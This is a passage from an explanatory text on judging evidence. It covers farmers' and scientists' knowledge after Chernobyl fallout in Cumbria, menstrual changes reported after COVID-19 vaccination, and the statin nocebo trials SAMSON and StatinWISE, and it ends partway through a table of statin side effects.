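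## Cumbrian sheep farmers and scientists after Chernobyl

The drug reports of 1963 each described one event or a few, but experience can also build up over years of doing the same work in the same place. Sheep farming provides a well-known test of that kind of knowledge. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists badly misjudged how long the problem would last, and they ignored much of what local farmers told them about sheep. The farmers knew better than the scientists on some questions but not on others, although people often retell the story as if the farmers were right throughout.

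The main source is fieldwork by the sociologist Brian Wynne, whose *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on more than 50 one- to two-hour interviews with farmers, farmers' wives, officials and scientists. The interviews took place after the official forecast had failed, so they are better evidence of how the farmers worked than of what they expected in June 1986.

### The three-week forecast

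At first, officials said the fallout posed no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb containing 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains the reasoning. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so once they stop eating it, the level in their meat halves about every 12 days:

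level after *t* days = starting level × ½^(*t* ÷ 12).

A lamb that started at 1,500 would fall to the limit in about a week, and even one at 3,300 would take no more than three weeks. The calculation was sound as long as the new grass was clean. Scientists expected clean grass because research on lowland soils had shown that clay binds caesium and keeps it out of plants. But the Cumbrian fells (hills) have acid, peaty soil in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up through the roots and the lambs ate it again.

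Wynne found that researchers had studied physical processes in peat, such as erosion, but not how caesium behaves in it chemically. However, some ecologists later said they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, whose advisers thought more like physicists. Wynne left that claim unresolved. If it is true, the government already had access to the science it needed.

On 24 July the ministry extended the ban indefinitely. At the start, 9,800 farms were under restriction, and 335 still were in early 2012, eight of them in Cumbria, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

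Lamb was not dangerous for all of that time. Wearne explains that the limit of 1,000 becquerels was never a line between safe and unsafe meat, and that the agency lifted the controls because the risk was very low, although some caesium remained. The agency estimated that even people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted farms would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year from it, well below the benchmark of 1 millisievert. Nisbet reports that the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had already fallen by about 90% by August 1990.

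### What the farmers knew

Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the valley pastures, where the grass was less contaminated. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer told Wynne that it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Farmers normally sell some lambs as they fatten, which leaves more grass for the others. Keeping them all would have harmed the lambs and the ewes needed to produce the next year's flock. Some farmers who followed the advice lost compensation because they had not sold within the required period.

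Another official expected caesium levels to fall when the sheep switched to imported feed, and mentioned straw. A farmer replied that no sheep would even look at straw. Farmers also knew that conditions varied between farms in the same valley and even within one farm, while officials applied the same rules to large areas.

The monitoring also gave farmers good reason to doubt the precision of the radiation readings. One farmer recalled a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the man doing the monitoring tested those again. Retesting only the failures biases the count of failures downwards, because sheep that wrongly passed don't get a second test.

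The most famous example is a field trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on separate plots, fenced sheep into each, and compared them with sheep on untreated plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the trial. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given.

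The farmers correctly predicted what would happen to the sheep, but their explanation, though plausible, is unproven. Wynne mentions in a note that the published report of the trial did record a loss of weight but gave bentonite as a possible cause. If the fenced sheep on untreated plots lost as much weight as the others, bentonite was probably not the cause, but Wynne doesn't report their weights.

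### What the farmers could not observe

Farmers can know peat well without knowing what caesium does in it, because nobody can see or smell that, or learn it from handling sheep. In *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, Waldman writes that the farmers predicted the contamination would last for years. But Wynne's paper records no such prediction, and Nisbet quotes a Welsh farmer who said they had presumed it would be over in weeks or months.

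The farmers also disagreed with the scientists about where the caesium came from. The Sellafield nuclear site, formerly Windscale, lies close to the fells, and a reactor fire there in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same area. When the restricted zone shrank to a crescent of hills near the site, many farmers concluded that Sellafield was the real source. One pointed out that the worst spots were where steam from the cooling towers met the fells.

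Scientists tested this by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about 2 to 1 in fallout from Chernobyl and about 10 to 1 in typical material from Sellafield. For at least a year, scientists told farmers that the ratio clearly pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half the caesium came from there, and the rest from sources that included nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. An equal mixture of new and old caesium would have a ratio of about 3.7 to 1, which only instruments can detect.

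Neither side was entirely right. The farmers were correct that some of the caesium predated Chernobyl, but any who thought none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong. The figure of one half doesn't show how much came from Sellafield, because it combines caesium from the fire and the weapons tests.

Many of the farmers' reasons were about trust. Wynne found that when asked about the caesium, they often talked about official secrecy after the 1957 fire. That secrecy was a good reason to discount official reassurances, but it couldn't show where the caesium came from. Officials would have denied that Sellafield was responsible whether or not it was, so farmers who no longer trusted them learned little from the denial.

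The farmers were right to ask for measurements taken on the high fells before 1986. The ministry sent figures from after the accident, and then older ones from the coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands before the accident. Some farmers suspected a cover-up, though neglect would also explain the gap.

### When experience produces reliable judgement

Psychologists have tried to work out in advance which kinds of experience deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long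 practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet these conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues they relied on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Feeling sure is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

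The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes *kind* learning environments, where feedback is accurate, from *wicked* ones, where it is misleading. His example of a wicked one is an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. In other settings the outcome is close to random, so people can learn little from it even when it is reported truthfully. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise note that experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

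The table applies these conditions to the farmers and to three everyday sources of advice.

| Judgement | Regular cues? | Practice and feedback | Trust from experience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer: will the valley grass last? | Yes | Every season, within days | High |
| Farmer: where did the caesium come from? | Only with instruments | None | Low |
| Parent: is my child unwell? | Yes | Constant, within hours or days | High |
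| Parent: will strict bedtimes make a confident adult? | Weak | A few children, over decades | Low |
| Manager: will this applicant do well? | Weak | Only on the people hired | Low |
| Investor: will this share beat the market? | Almost none | Frequent, but mostly luck | Very low |

A parent who has seen a child on thousands of ordinary days may notice that something is wrong before a stranger could. But the parent never sees how the child would have turned out with different bedtimes.

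A hiring manager's environment can be wicked as well as unpredictable. The manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, and may give a favoured recruit better training, which helps make the manager's prediction come true. The manager's account of the job's daily work deserves much more trust than predictions about who will do it well.

Investors get plenty of feedback, but it is hard to learn from. If 1,000 people each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 would do so five years running, and they would probably credit their own skill. Experience can still teach investors useful things, such as whether they tend to panic and sell when prices fall.

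Kahneman and Klein cite a review of many occupations that fits this pattern. It found expertise among livestock judges and soil judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers and people who select staff. They add that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work, which they call *fractionated expertise*. An advisor should therefore assess each claim separately instead of deciding whether to trust the person. This applies to scientists too, since those who made the three-week forecast understood caesium in clay but had little evidence about peat.

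### Whether everyone affected is an expert

Wynne's study became a standard example of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, object to the phrase because a layperson is by definition not an expert. They call the farmers *experience-based experts*, a small group of specialists whose uncertified skill came from practice. On this view, the farmers and the scientists were two groups of experts who each knew part of the answer.

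Collins and Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough to do the work of a field and add to it, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold a useful conversation with the people who do that work. The farmers could contribute knowledge about hill sheep without learning any physics, as long as the scientists, or a go-between, understood enough about farming to use it.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans worry that if people can count as experts without a certificate, the category could expand to include everyone. They therefore separate knowledge from the right to a say. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had a right to a say because their money was at stake, but the farmers would still have had the knowledge of sheep.

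Seeing something happen isn't enough to understand it either. In 1984, American officials crashed an empty airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. Television viewers saw it burn, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists noted that the crash was more severe than planned, that the fire was milder than it looked, and that some passengers could have escaped.

The distinction is useful, but Collins and Evans give the farmers too much credit for their long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive land. People who live beside contamination learn very little about it unless they have instruments to measure it.

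Wynne answered them in *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003). He returned to the dispute in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”* (2008), where he asked whether such conflicts are about knowledge and expertise or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. The distinction mattered in Cumbria, where scientists were asking when lamb would fall below 1,000 becquerels, while farmers were asking whether they would still have a viable flock in the spring. Even a perfect forecast would not have settled who should bear the losses. But being affected gave the farmers no special insight into where the caesium came from, so Wynne's argument doesn't remove the need to ask who knows what.

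The case also can't show how often local people are right when they disagree with experts. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* observes that cases where local knowledge did better had become "favored sites" for research.

### What an advisor could have said in summer 1986

Suppose a farmer asked in late August whether to keep the lambs until the ban ended. By then the ministry let farmers sell contaminated sheep if the animals were marked with paint, but marked sheep fetched very low prices.

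An advisor could have said that nobody had good grounds for giving a date. The three-week forecast had already failed, and it was based on research from clay soils, while the farmer's land was peat. That was enough reason to treat any new promise of a quick end as unproven, though not enough to predict 26 years. The advisor could have admitted this without necessarily losing the farmer's trust. Wynne found that scientists at a nearby research station had a better reputation than government scientists because they were more open about uncertainty and listened to farmers.

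The advisor could also have suggested measuring the caesium in lambs left on the fell, then measuring it again three weeks later. If the grass was now clean, the level should have fallen to about 30% of where it started. If it stayed well above that in several lambs, they were probably still eating caesium, and the farmer should expect a long wait.

In the meantime, the decision depended on the farmer's knowledge as well as the scientists'. Suppose, using invented prices, that a marked lamb would sell for £15 now and an unmarked one for £30 in a month, and that keeping it would cost £5. Waiting would make sense if the lamb's chance of passing by then was above one in three. If the valley grass was nearly gone and waiting would really cost £12, the chance would have to be above 80%. The farmer was the best judge of the cost of waiting, so the advisor should have used the farmer's figure.

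If the farmer also blamed Sellafield, the advisor could have said that the isotope ratio indicated Chernobyl was a major source but didn't rule out older contamination, and that it was worth asking scientists how much of the contamination came from each. The answer would matter for deciding who was responsible, but it wouldn't change what to do with the lambs that autumn.

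## Changes in periods after COVID-19 vaccination

People can tell when their period is late or unusually heavy, whereas the Cumbrian farmers couldn't see caesium in the grass. On 24 February 2021 Kate Clancy, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, posted on Twitter that a week and a half after her first dose of the Moderna COVID-19 vaccine, her period had come about a day early and was far heavier than usual. She asked whether others had noticed changes, and the post drew more than 400 comments. According to The Fuller Project, a news organisation, some came from people who normally had no periods but had started to bleed.

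In April Clancy and Katharine Lee, a researcher at Washington University, launched a survey. Beckman Institute's *Clancy collects data on COVID-19 vaccine, menstruation* (2021) reports that they received 19,000 responses within a week, and that dozens of people emailed Clancy to say they had tried to report such symptoms and been dismissed. St. Louis Public Radio's *People are reporting unusual periods after receiving COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) noted on 23 April that nobody had yet published a study of a possible link.

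The vaccine trials couldn't fill the gap because they did not collect menstrual outcomes, according to Edelman, Boniface and colleagues (2022), in *Association between menstrual cycle length and covid-19 vaccination*. In July 2021, a group advising the British government, the Commission on Human Medicines' *COVID-19 Vaccines Benefit Risk Expert Working Group*, noted in its minutes that trials had shown no evidence of an effect, but that they tend to collect such data in a poorly standardised way. The lack of evidence therefore mostly reflected a lack of proper study.

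Official replies were often firmer than that. In June 2021 the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, wrote that current evidence "does not suggest an increased risk" of menstrual disorders. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists indicated that the problems were probably coincidental, according to The Ferret's *FFS explains*. In August, the MHRA wrote in *COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) that its evaluation "does not support a link". Australia's regulator, the TGA, also investigated that year and found no evidence of a link.

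One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, called an effect on periods "vanishingly unlikely". Such a claim needs a good reason to expect no effect. The expert's reason was that period problems are not generally related to immunisation. But Clancy points out in the University of Illinois' *Researchers analyzed reports from more than 35,000 people* (2022) that vaccines against typhoid, hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are sometimes associated with menstrual changes. Immune cells also help to control how the lining of the womb builds up and breaks down.

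The official position changed in October 2022, 20 months after Clancy's post, when the European Medicines Agency's safety committee decided to add heavy menstrual bleeding to the product information for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines (Smaardijk, Jajou and colleagues, 2024, *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination*). By late November the MHRA was making the same change, though it still saw no support for a link with other changes to periods.

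### Why the number of reports couldn't settle it

Gibson, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study*, cite over 50,000 reports of period changes to the MHRA, and over 11,000 to the main US reporting system by April 2022. The British figure counts symptoms rather than people. The MHRA's running summary, *Coronavirus vaccine*, lists 51,695 suspected reactions in 40,327 reports up to 23 November 2022, after about 88.1 million doses given to women, or roughly one report per 2,200 doses.

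The MHRA repeatedly described the number of reports as low, but this is weak reassurance because few people report side effects. In the trials, common side effects such as headaches followed more than one in ten doses. The MHRA received only two to five reports of any kind per 1,000 doses, so at most about one in 20 people with a common side effect reported it.

The 40,000 reports did not establish a link either, because periods vary so much without any vaccine. In the study by Edelman's team, 5% of unvaccinated people had a cycle that differed from their usual length by at least eight days during the comparison month. Many thousands of such changes would have followed even a harmless injection, as with headaches after the invented tea.

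Willingness to report also varied. The Dutch monitoring centre, Lareb, had received 24,090 reports by 29 March 2022, according to its *Covid19 vaccines and menstrual disorders update* (2022). That was about 60% of the British total that spring, though the Netherlands has roughly a quarter of Britain's population. Dutch reports peaked when the media discussed the subject, but the peaks also coincided with new age groups becoming eligible for vaccination.

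### Whether the vaccines changed anything

To separate the vaccines' effect from ordinary variation, researchers needed period records from before vaccination, and period-tracking apps had millions of them. *Association Between Menstrual Cycle Length and Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Vaccination* (2022), by Edelman's team, covered about 4,000 Americans and found that cycles were 0.64 days longer after the first dose and 0.79 days longer after the second. The team then studied 14,936 vaccinated and 4,686 unvaccinated users of the Natural Cycles app around the world. For each vaccinated person, they compared the cycle containing the dose with the average of the three cycles before vaccination. For each unvaccinated person, they compared the fourth consecutive cycle with the average of the first three.

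Gibson's team did a similar analysis with data from Apple's health app. *Associations Among Menstrual Cycle Length, Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19), and Vaccination* (Alvergne, Boniface and colleagues, 2023) added a group who had caught COVID-19. *Menstrual Cycle Length Changes Following Vaccination Against Influenza Alone or With COVID-19* (Boniface, Darney and colleagues, 2025) studied flu vaccines, which doctors had been giving for decades with hardly any research on how they affect periods.

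| Study | People | Average increase in cycle length |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 19,622 | 0.71 days (first dose), 0.56 days (second) |
| Gibson and colleagues | 9,652 | 0.50 days (first dose), 0.39 days (second) |
| Alvergne and colleagues | 6,514 | 1.14 days (vaccine), 1.45 days (infection) |
| Boniface and colleagues | 1,501 | 0.40 days (flu vaccine), 0.49 days (flu and COVID-19 vaccines together) |

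The figures from Gibson's team are for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The difference between vaccination and infection in the third row could be due to chance.

The agreement is impressive, but part of it may come from a shared bias. A long cycle contains more days on which a vaccination could fall, so the cycles in which people have vaccinations will be longer than average even if the vaccine does nothing. Gibson and colleagues mention this problem, and their data allow a rough estimate of its size. If vaccinations fall on random days, the average length of the cycles they land in is

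usual average + (standard deviation² ÷ usual average).

In the Apple data, the standard deviation of one person's cycle lengths was typically 4.2 days. With a usual length of 29 days, the bias is 4.2² ÷ 29, or about 0.6 days, which is as large as the effect Gibson's team found. The unvaccinated group in Edelman's study doesn't correct for this bias, because the researchers chose that group's cycles by their place in the sequence rather than by whether they included a particular date.

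Alvergne and colleagues chose the comparison cycle by date, using the one that contained 31 January 2021. This method favours long cycles equally in both groups, and they still found a difference of 1.14 days. However, the comparison group had only 421 people, and the result for vaccination did not hold for all the other dates they tried.

The timing of vaccination within the cycle doesn't settle whether the vaccine or the bias explains the longer cycles. In the flu study, cycles were 0.82 days longer when people had the flu vaccine before ovulation, and no longer than usual when they had it afterwards. An immune response that delayed ovulation would produce this pattern, but so would the bias. The part of the cycle after ovulation lasts about 14 days in nearly everyone, so the extra days in a long cycle, when a vaccination could happen, come before ovulation.

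A small average delay is therefore likely, though less certain than figures to two decimal places suggest. Separate evidence about bleeding also supports the view that the vaccines changed people's periods.

### How large the change was

An average delay of 0.71 days could mean that everybody's period came 17 hours late, or that about 7% of people had a ten-day delay and the rest had none. A 17-hour delay would be trivial, but a ten-day delay would give many people good reason to take a pregnancy test.

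Edelman's data fall between these extremes. Cycle length changed by eight days or more for 6.2% of vaccinated people and 5.0% of unvaccinated people. About a third of the excess came from 743 people who had both doses in a single cycle, 13.5% of whom had a change that large. Among people who had one dose per cycle, 5.8% did, and the difference from 5.0% is small enough that it could be due to chance. The people who had both doses in one cycle made up only 5% of the vaccinated group, but their cycles were 3.70 days longer on average, so they accounted for about a quarter of the group's average increase after the first dose.

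The result for two doses is probably inflated too. Pfizer's doses were usually three weeks apart and Moderna's four, so a cycle had to be fairly long to contain both. Gibson's team found the same bias in the opposite direction, as cycles that fitted between two doses were 1.94 days shorter than usual.

Cycle length is also a very poor measure of heavy bleeding, which was Clancy's main complaint. Her period came slightly early, so a study of cycle length would have recorded her experience as a small change in the opposite direction. Edelman's team also counted days of bleeding and found almost no change, but a very heavy period can last as many days as a light one.

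Norwegian researchers asked participants directly how heavy their periods were. Smaardijk and colleagues report that young women in one Norwegian cohort were 1.90 times as likely to have unusually heavy bleeding in the first cycle after a first dose as in the last cycle before it. The ratio for the second dose was 1.84. The share reporting stronger period pain than usual rose from 11.4% to 14.6% around the first dose and from 9.8% to 16% around the second. Another Norwegian study, of girls aged 12 to 15, found that heavier bleeding was 1.61 times as likely after vaccination.

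If the ratio of 1.90 is right, then out of every 190 women who had an unusually heavy period after a first dose, 100 would have had one anyway and the vaccine caused the other 90. Any one of the 190 women who blamed the vaccine would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the vaccine was causing heavy periods on a large scale.

The true ratio may be lower, because these are women's own accounts and publicity or a nocebo effect could have influenced them. Alvergne, Woon and Male (2022), in *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination on the timing and flow of menstrual periods*, analysed daily diaries from 79 people who joined before one of their doses. They found no change in flow, but a study that small could easily miss one. Smaardijk's team reviewed 61 studies and found more menstrual disorders after vaccination in all of them. However, 40 were one-off surveys and most of the 61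 had no control group, which makes their agreement less persuasive.

Surveys can greatly overstate how common a symptom is, because people with something to report are more likely to respond. In Clancy and Lee's survey, 66% of postmenopausal respondents reported bleeding. A Swedish study of about 2.6 million vaccinated women found that the rate of postmenopausal bleeding was 28% higher than expected in the week after a third dose. The survey could show that it was happening, but not how often. The app studies could not have detected it because they left out postmenopausal women. Edelman's study also excluded users of hormonal contraception and people whose cycles were usually very short or very long.

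### How long it lasted, and whether it affected fertility

Most people's cycles soon returned to normal. In Edelman's study, people who had one dose per cycle were back to their usual length in the next cycle, while those who had two in the same cycle were still 0.65 days above the comparison group. Gibson's team found no lasting increase in any of the four cycles after vaccination. But averages can hide exceptions. In the flu study, 18 of the 75 people with a change of eight days or more had another change that large in the following cycle, though some of them may have had irregular periods anyway. Heavier bleeding usually settled within a few months, but one study in Smaardijk's review reported that it could last more than five.

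Some people wrongly took these changes as a sign that the vaccines caused infertility. In a 2021 BMJ editorial quoted by Medical Brief, the immunologist Victoria Male pointed out that vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the trials had unintended pregnancies at similar rates. Pregnancy rates were also similar between vaccinated and unvaccinated patients at fertility clinics. The MHRA wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest" harm to fertility. Braithwaite wanted doctors to drop that phrase, but in this case researchers had looked for evidence of harm.

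### Reassurance and trust

Officials had reason to worry about frightening people. In 2013 Japan suspended its HPV vaccination programme after reports of side effects that included menstrual disturbances. Boniface and colleagues report that uptake fell from 70% to less than 1%, and cite an estimate that the drop will lead to about 10,000 preventable deaths from cervical cancer over 50 years. False claims about fertility were already putting young women off COVID-19 vaccines.

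However, the Japanese example is a poor argument for denying a possible side effect. Japan's government withdrew its support for the vaccine, which is a much stronger signal than saying that a temporary change is possible and being studied. Boniface and colleagues attribute the lasting damage to a lack of data to answer the reports, which is a reason to investigate early.

Male made the same case at the time, and City A.M.'s *Covid-19* quotes her warning that failing to investigate "is likely to fuel these fears". Her warning was a prediction. The emails to Clancy show that some people felt dismissed, but not how many of them then refused a vaccine. An experiment that gave people differently worded advice and recorded who then got vaccinated would be better evidence for either side.

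The British advisers' minutes are the best evidence that official caution went too far. The advisers noted how weak the trial data were, but still recommended "clear positive communication" to emphasise "the absence of causal association with the vaccines". They treated a lack of good evidence as grounds for assuring people that there was no effect. Two days earlier, the MHRA had refused to release its review of the reports. In its reply, *Freedom of Information request on changes to menstruation following COVID-19 vaccination* (2021), the MHRA said that the review was still going on and "decisions have not yet been made".

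The advisers didn't need to claim that the vaccines had no effect on periods. They had also agreed that short-term changes to the cycle would not generally indicate a change in fertility, which addressed the most important fear. When regulators added heavy bleeding to the list of side effects the following year, the advice on fertility was still true, but anyone who remembered the false claim about periods had a reason to doubt that advice too.

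### An answer for April 2021

Suppose a woman wrote to an advisor in late April 2021 that her first period after her first dose was her heaviest in years. She asked whether the vaccine had caused it, whether it could affect her fertility, and whether to have the second dose.

Earlier that month, the MHRA had announced a likely link between the AstraZeneca vaccine and very rare blood clots with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The advisor should therefore have started by asking which vaccine she had received and telling her to get urgent help for a severe headache, breathlessness or a rash like small bruises. Bleeding after the menopause, or bleeding heavy enough to make her feel faint, would also have been a reason to see a doctor promptly.

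The advisor could have accepted her description of the period and said that nobody yet knew whether the vaccine was responsible. The trials had not recorded periods. Thousands of others were describing something similar, but many people have an unusually heavy period in any given month. A temporary effect was plausible because the immune system affects the womb. The advisor could reasonably have put the chance that the vaccines could do this to some people at about 50%, and the chance that the vaccine explained her own case somewhat lower.

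The advisor could have added that one unusual period is not a sign of infertility, and that there was no good reason to expect the vaccine to cause infertility. She could decide about the second dose without knowing what had caused the unusual period. If she rated the harm of another heavy period at 1 and the benefit of better protection from COVID-19 at 20, the dose would be worth taking even if another heavy period were certain. Someone with severe anaemia might rate the harm much higher and should have talked to a doctor first.

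Finally, the advisor could have suggested that she report the change to the regulator, the MHRA, and write down the dates and heaviness of her next few periods. The MHRA was then asking for reports of any suspected side effects other than the known, mild ones. The second dose would act as a rechallenge: if she had a normal period and then another very heavy one after that dose, the vaccine would be more likely to be the cause, though knowing she had just had it could influence how heavy the period seemed to her.

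## Symptoms blamed on statins

Research on statins has measured how strongly people's expectations can affect their symptoms. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people take them, but most who start eventually stop, most commonly because of side effects such as aching muscles. The aches are real, but the drug usually doesn't cause them.

### Why people on a statin notice new aches

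People usually start a statin in middle age or later and take it for years, so many of the ordinary aches of ageing begin while they are on it. Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, pooled the records of 123,940 people from 19 double-blind trials, in which neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was taking a statin and who was taking a placebo. Over about four years, 27.1% of the people on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of those on placebo.

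Nearly all of the difference arose in the first year, when muscle symptoms were reported 1.07 times as often on statins as on placebo. By the same calculation as for the vaccine and heavy periods, the drug accounted for 7 in 107, or about 1 in 15, of the muscle symptoms reported on a statin that year. For the most intensive doses, the ratio was 1.11 and the share was about 1 in 10.

A statin is much more likely to be the cause when the symptom is myopathy, a rare and serious form of muscle damage. In the first year, myopathy was about three times as common on statins as on placebo, so the drug caused roughly two-thirds of the cases among people taking it. Someone who blames a statin for myopathy is therefore probably right, unlike someone who blames it for aching legs, even though myopathy is far rarer.

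People can develop real symptoms, on top of ordinary aches, because they expect a treatment to harm them. This is the *nocebo effect*, the counterpart of the placebo effect. Friends, news stories and the leaflet in the packet can create the expectation, and leaflets seldom mention how often people on placebo had the same symptom.

Reports of a symptom can also prompt more reports. A cardiologist interviewed in *Why Patients Fear Statins Will Affect Their Memory* (Halpern, 2026) traces much of the fear of memory loss to a 2012 label change. The US Food and Drug Administration had received anecdotal reports of forgetfulness, and the new label mentioned them, adding that the symptoms were generally not serious and cleared up after people stopped the drug. Anyone who read the label then had a reason to blame the statin the next time they forgot a name.

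People who test a statin on themselves can easily become more convinced that it causes their symptoms without learning whether it does. They tend to stop taking it when they feel worst, and would probably have improved anyway. They tend to restart when they feel well, and are likely to feel worse later even if the drug has no effect. Statisticians call this return toward their usual state *regression to the mean*, and it can make a harmless tablet appear to cause symptoms several times in a row.

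### The SAMSON trial

In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) tried to separate symptoms caused by statins from symptoms caused by the act of taking a tablet. Their trial, SAMSON, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms and didn't intend to restart. All had developed symptoms within two weeks of starting a statin, and 12 had tried at least four different statins or doses.

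Each person received 12 bottles, one for each month. Four contained atorvastatin, a common statin, at 20 mg a day. Four contained identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. A statistician put the bottles in random order. Participants could tell when a bottle was empty, but not whether a tablet was the statin or the placebo. Every day they used a phone app to score their symptoms from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). They could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill, and then started the next bottle at the usual time.

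| | No tablets | Placebo | Statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average symptom score | 8.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Months stopped early | n/a | 38 of 221 (17.2%) | 46 of 213 (21.6%) |
| Score more than halved within three days of stopping | n/a | 60% of occasions | 50% of occasions |

Participants felt about twice as ill in the months with statin tablets as in the months without, so they had been right that the tablets made them ill. But they felt almost as bad on placebo. Howard's team expressed this as a *nocebo ratio*, the share of the extra symptoms on statin tablets that also appeared on placebo:

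nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) ÷ (statin score − no-tablet score) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 = 0.89.

The team reported a ratio of 0.90, calculated from unrounded scores. By this estimate, taking a tablet caused about 90% of the extra symptoms, and the statin in it caused the other 10%.

The ratio is less exact than it looks. The gap between statin and placebo was 0.9 points, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the drug could account for anywhere from none to about 30% of the symptoms. The team had also planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average them, but some people felt no worse on the statin than on nothing, which made the denominator close to zero or negative. The average was 2.2, with a plausible range from −62 to 67, so a statistician advised pooling everyone's scores before calculating the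 ratio. Changing a trial's main measure after results start to come in is normally a warning sign, but here the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

The timing of symptoms didn't help to identify the statin as the cause either. Symptoms came on just as strongly after people started placebo, and faded just as fast after they stopped it. This limits the value of rechallenge, which made several of the 1963 drug reports convincing. Someone whose legs ache every time they restart a statin has good evidence that taking the tablets brings on the ache, but can't tell whether the cause is the statin or their expectation of an ache.

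Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped some of their tablets early during the trial. Each participant had reviewed their own results with a doctor and a nurse. Another four planned to restart, while 18 stayed off the drug, citing side effects. Without a comparison group, the trial can't show how many would have restarted after a good conversation alone, but all 60 had originally meant never to take a statin again.

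### A second trial

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial called StatinWISE. The trial recruited 200 patients from general practices in England and Wales who had stopped a statin because of muscle symptoms or were thinking of doing so. Each patient was assigned six two-month periods, three on atorvastatin 20 mg and three on placebo, in random order. Patients scored their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 on the last seven days of each period, so that the effects of the previous tablets had time to wear off.

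The average score was 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. After adjusting for how many periods each person completed, Herrett's team estimated the difference at 0.11 points in the statin's favour, with a plausible range from 0.36 in its favour to 0.14 against. Any average harm from this dose was therefore very small. But only 151 of the 200 patients supplied enough scores to be included in the analysis, and 86 dropped out before the end. Intolerable muscle symptoms led 18 people to withdraw during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period, a difference that could be chance or a small real effect.

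StatinWISE had no months without tablets, so it could show that the statin was no worse than placebo, but not how much of the pain was nocebo and how much would have been there anyway. SAMSON could separate the two because it included months when participants were given empty bottles and took no tablets.

Of the 113 patients who finished and received their results, 74 had restarted a statin or intended to. The results seem to have made only a modest difference. The share was 68% among the 96 patients who learned that statins were probably not causing their symptoms, and 53% among the 17 who learned that statins might be contributing. Seventeen people are too few for a firm comparison, but months of managing on the tablets may have reassured patients as much as the results did.

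### The other side effects on the label

Muscle pain is one of dozens of side effects listed for statins. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) examines the others. The paper is by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools the original records of large statin trials. It covers 23 double-blind trials with 154,664 participants. Nineteen of the trials compared a statin with placebo, and four compared a stronger regimen with a weaker one.

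The team took the side effects listed in the official product information for five statins, set aside muscle problems and diabetes, which they had already studied, and merged similar terms. That left 66 side effects. About three would look statistically significant by chance even if statins caused none of them, so the team used a stricter test, and four remained significant.

| Side effect | On statin, per 10,000 people a year | On placebo | Excess |
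|---|---|---|---|
| Raised liver enzymes (transaminases) | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| Other abnormal liver tests | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Changes in the urine, mainly extra protein | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Swelling from fluid (oedema) | 138 | 131 | 7 |

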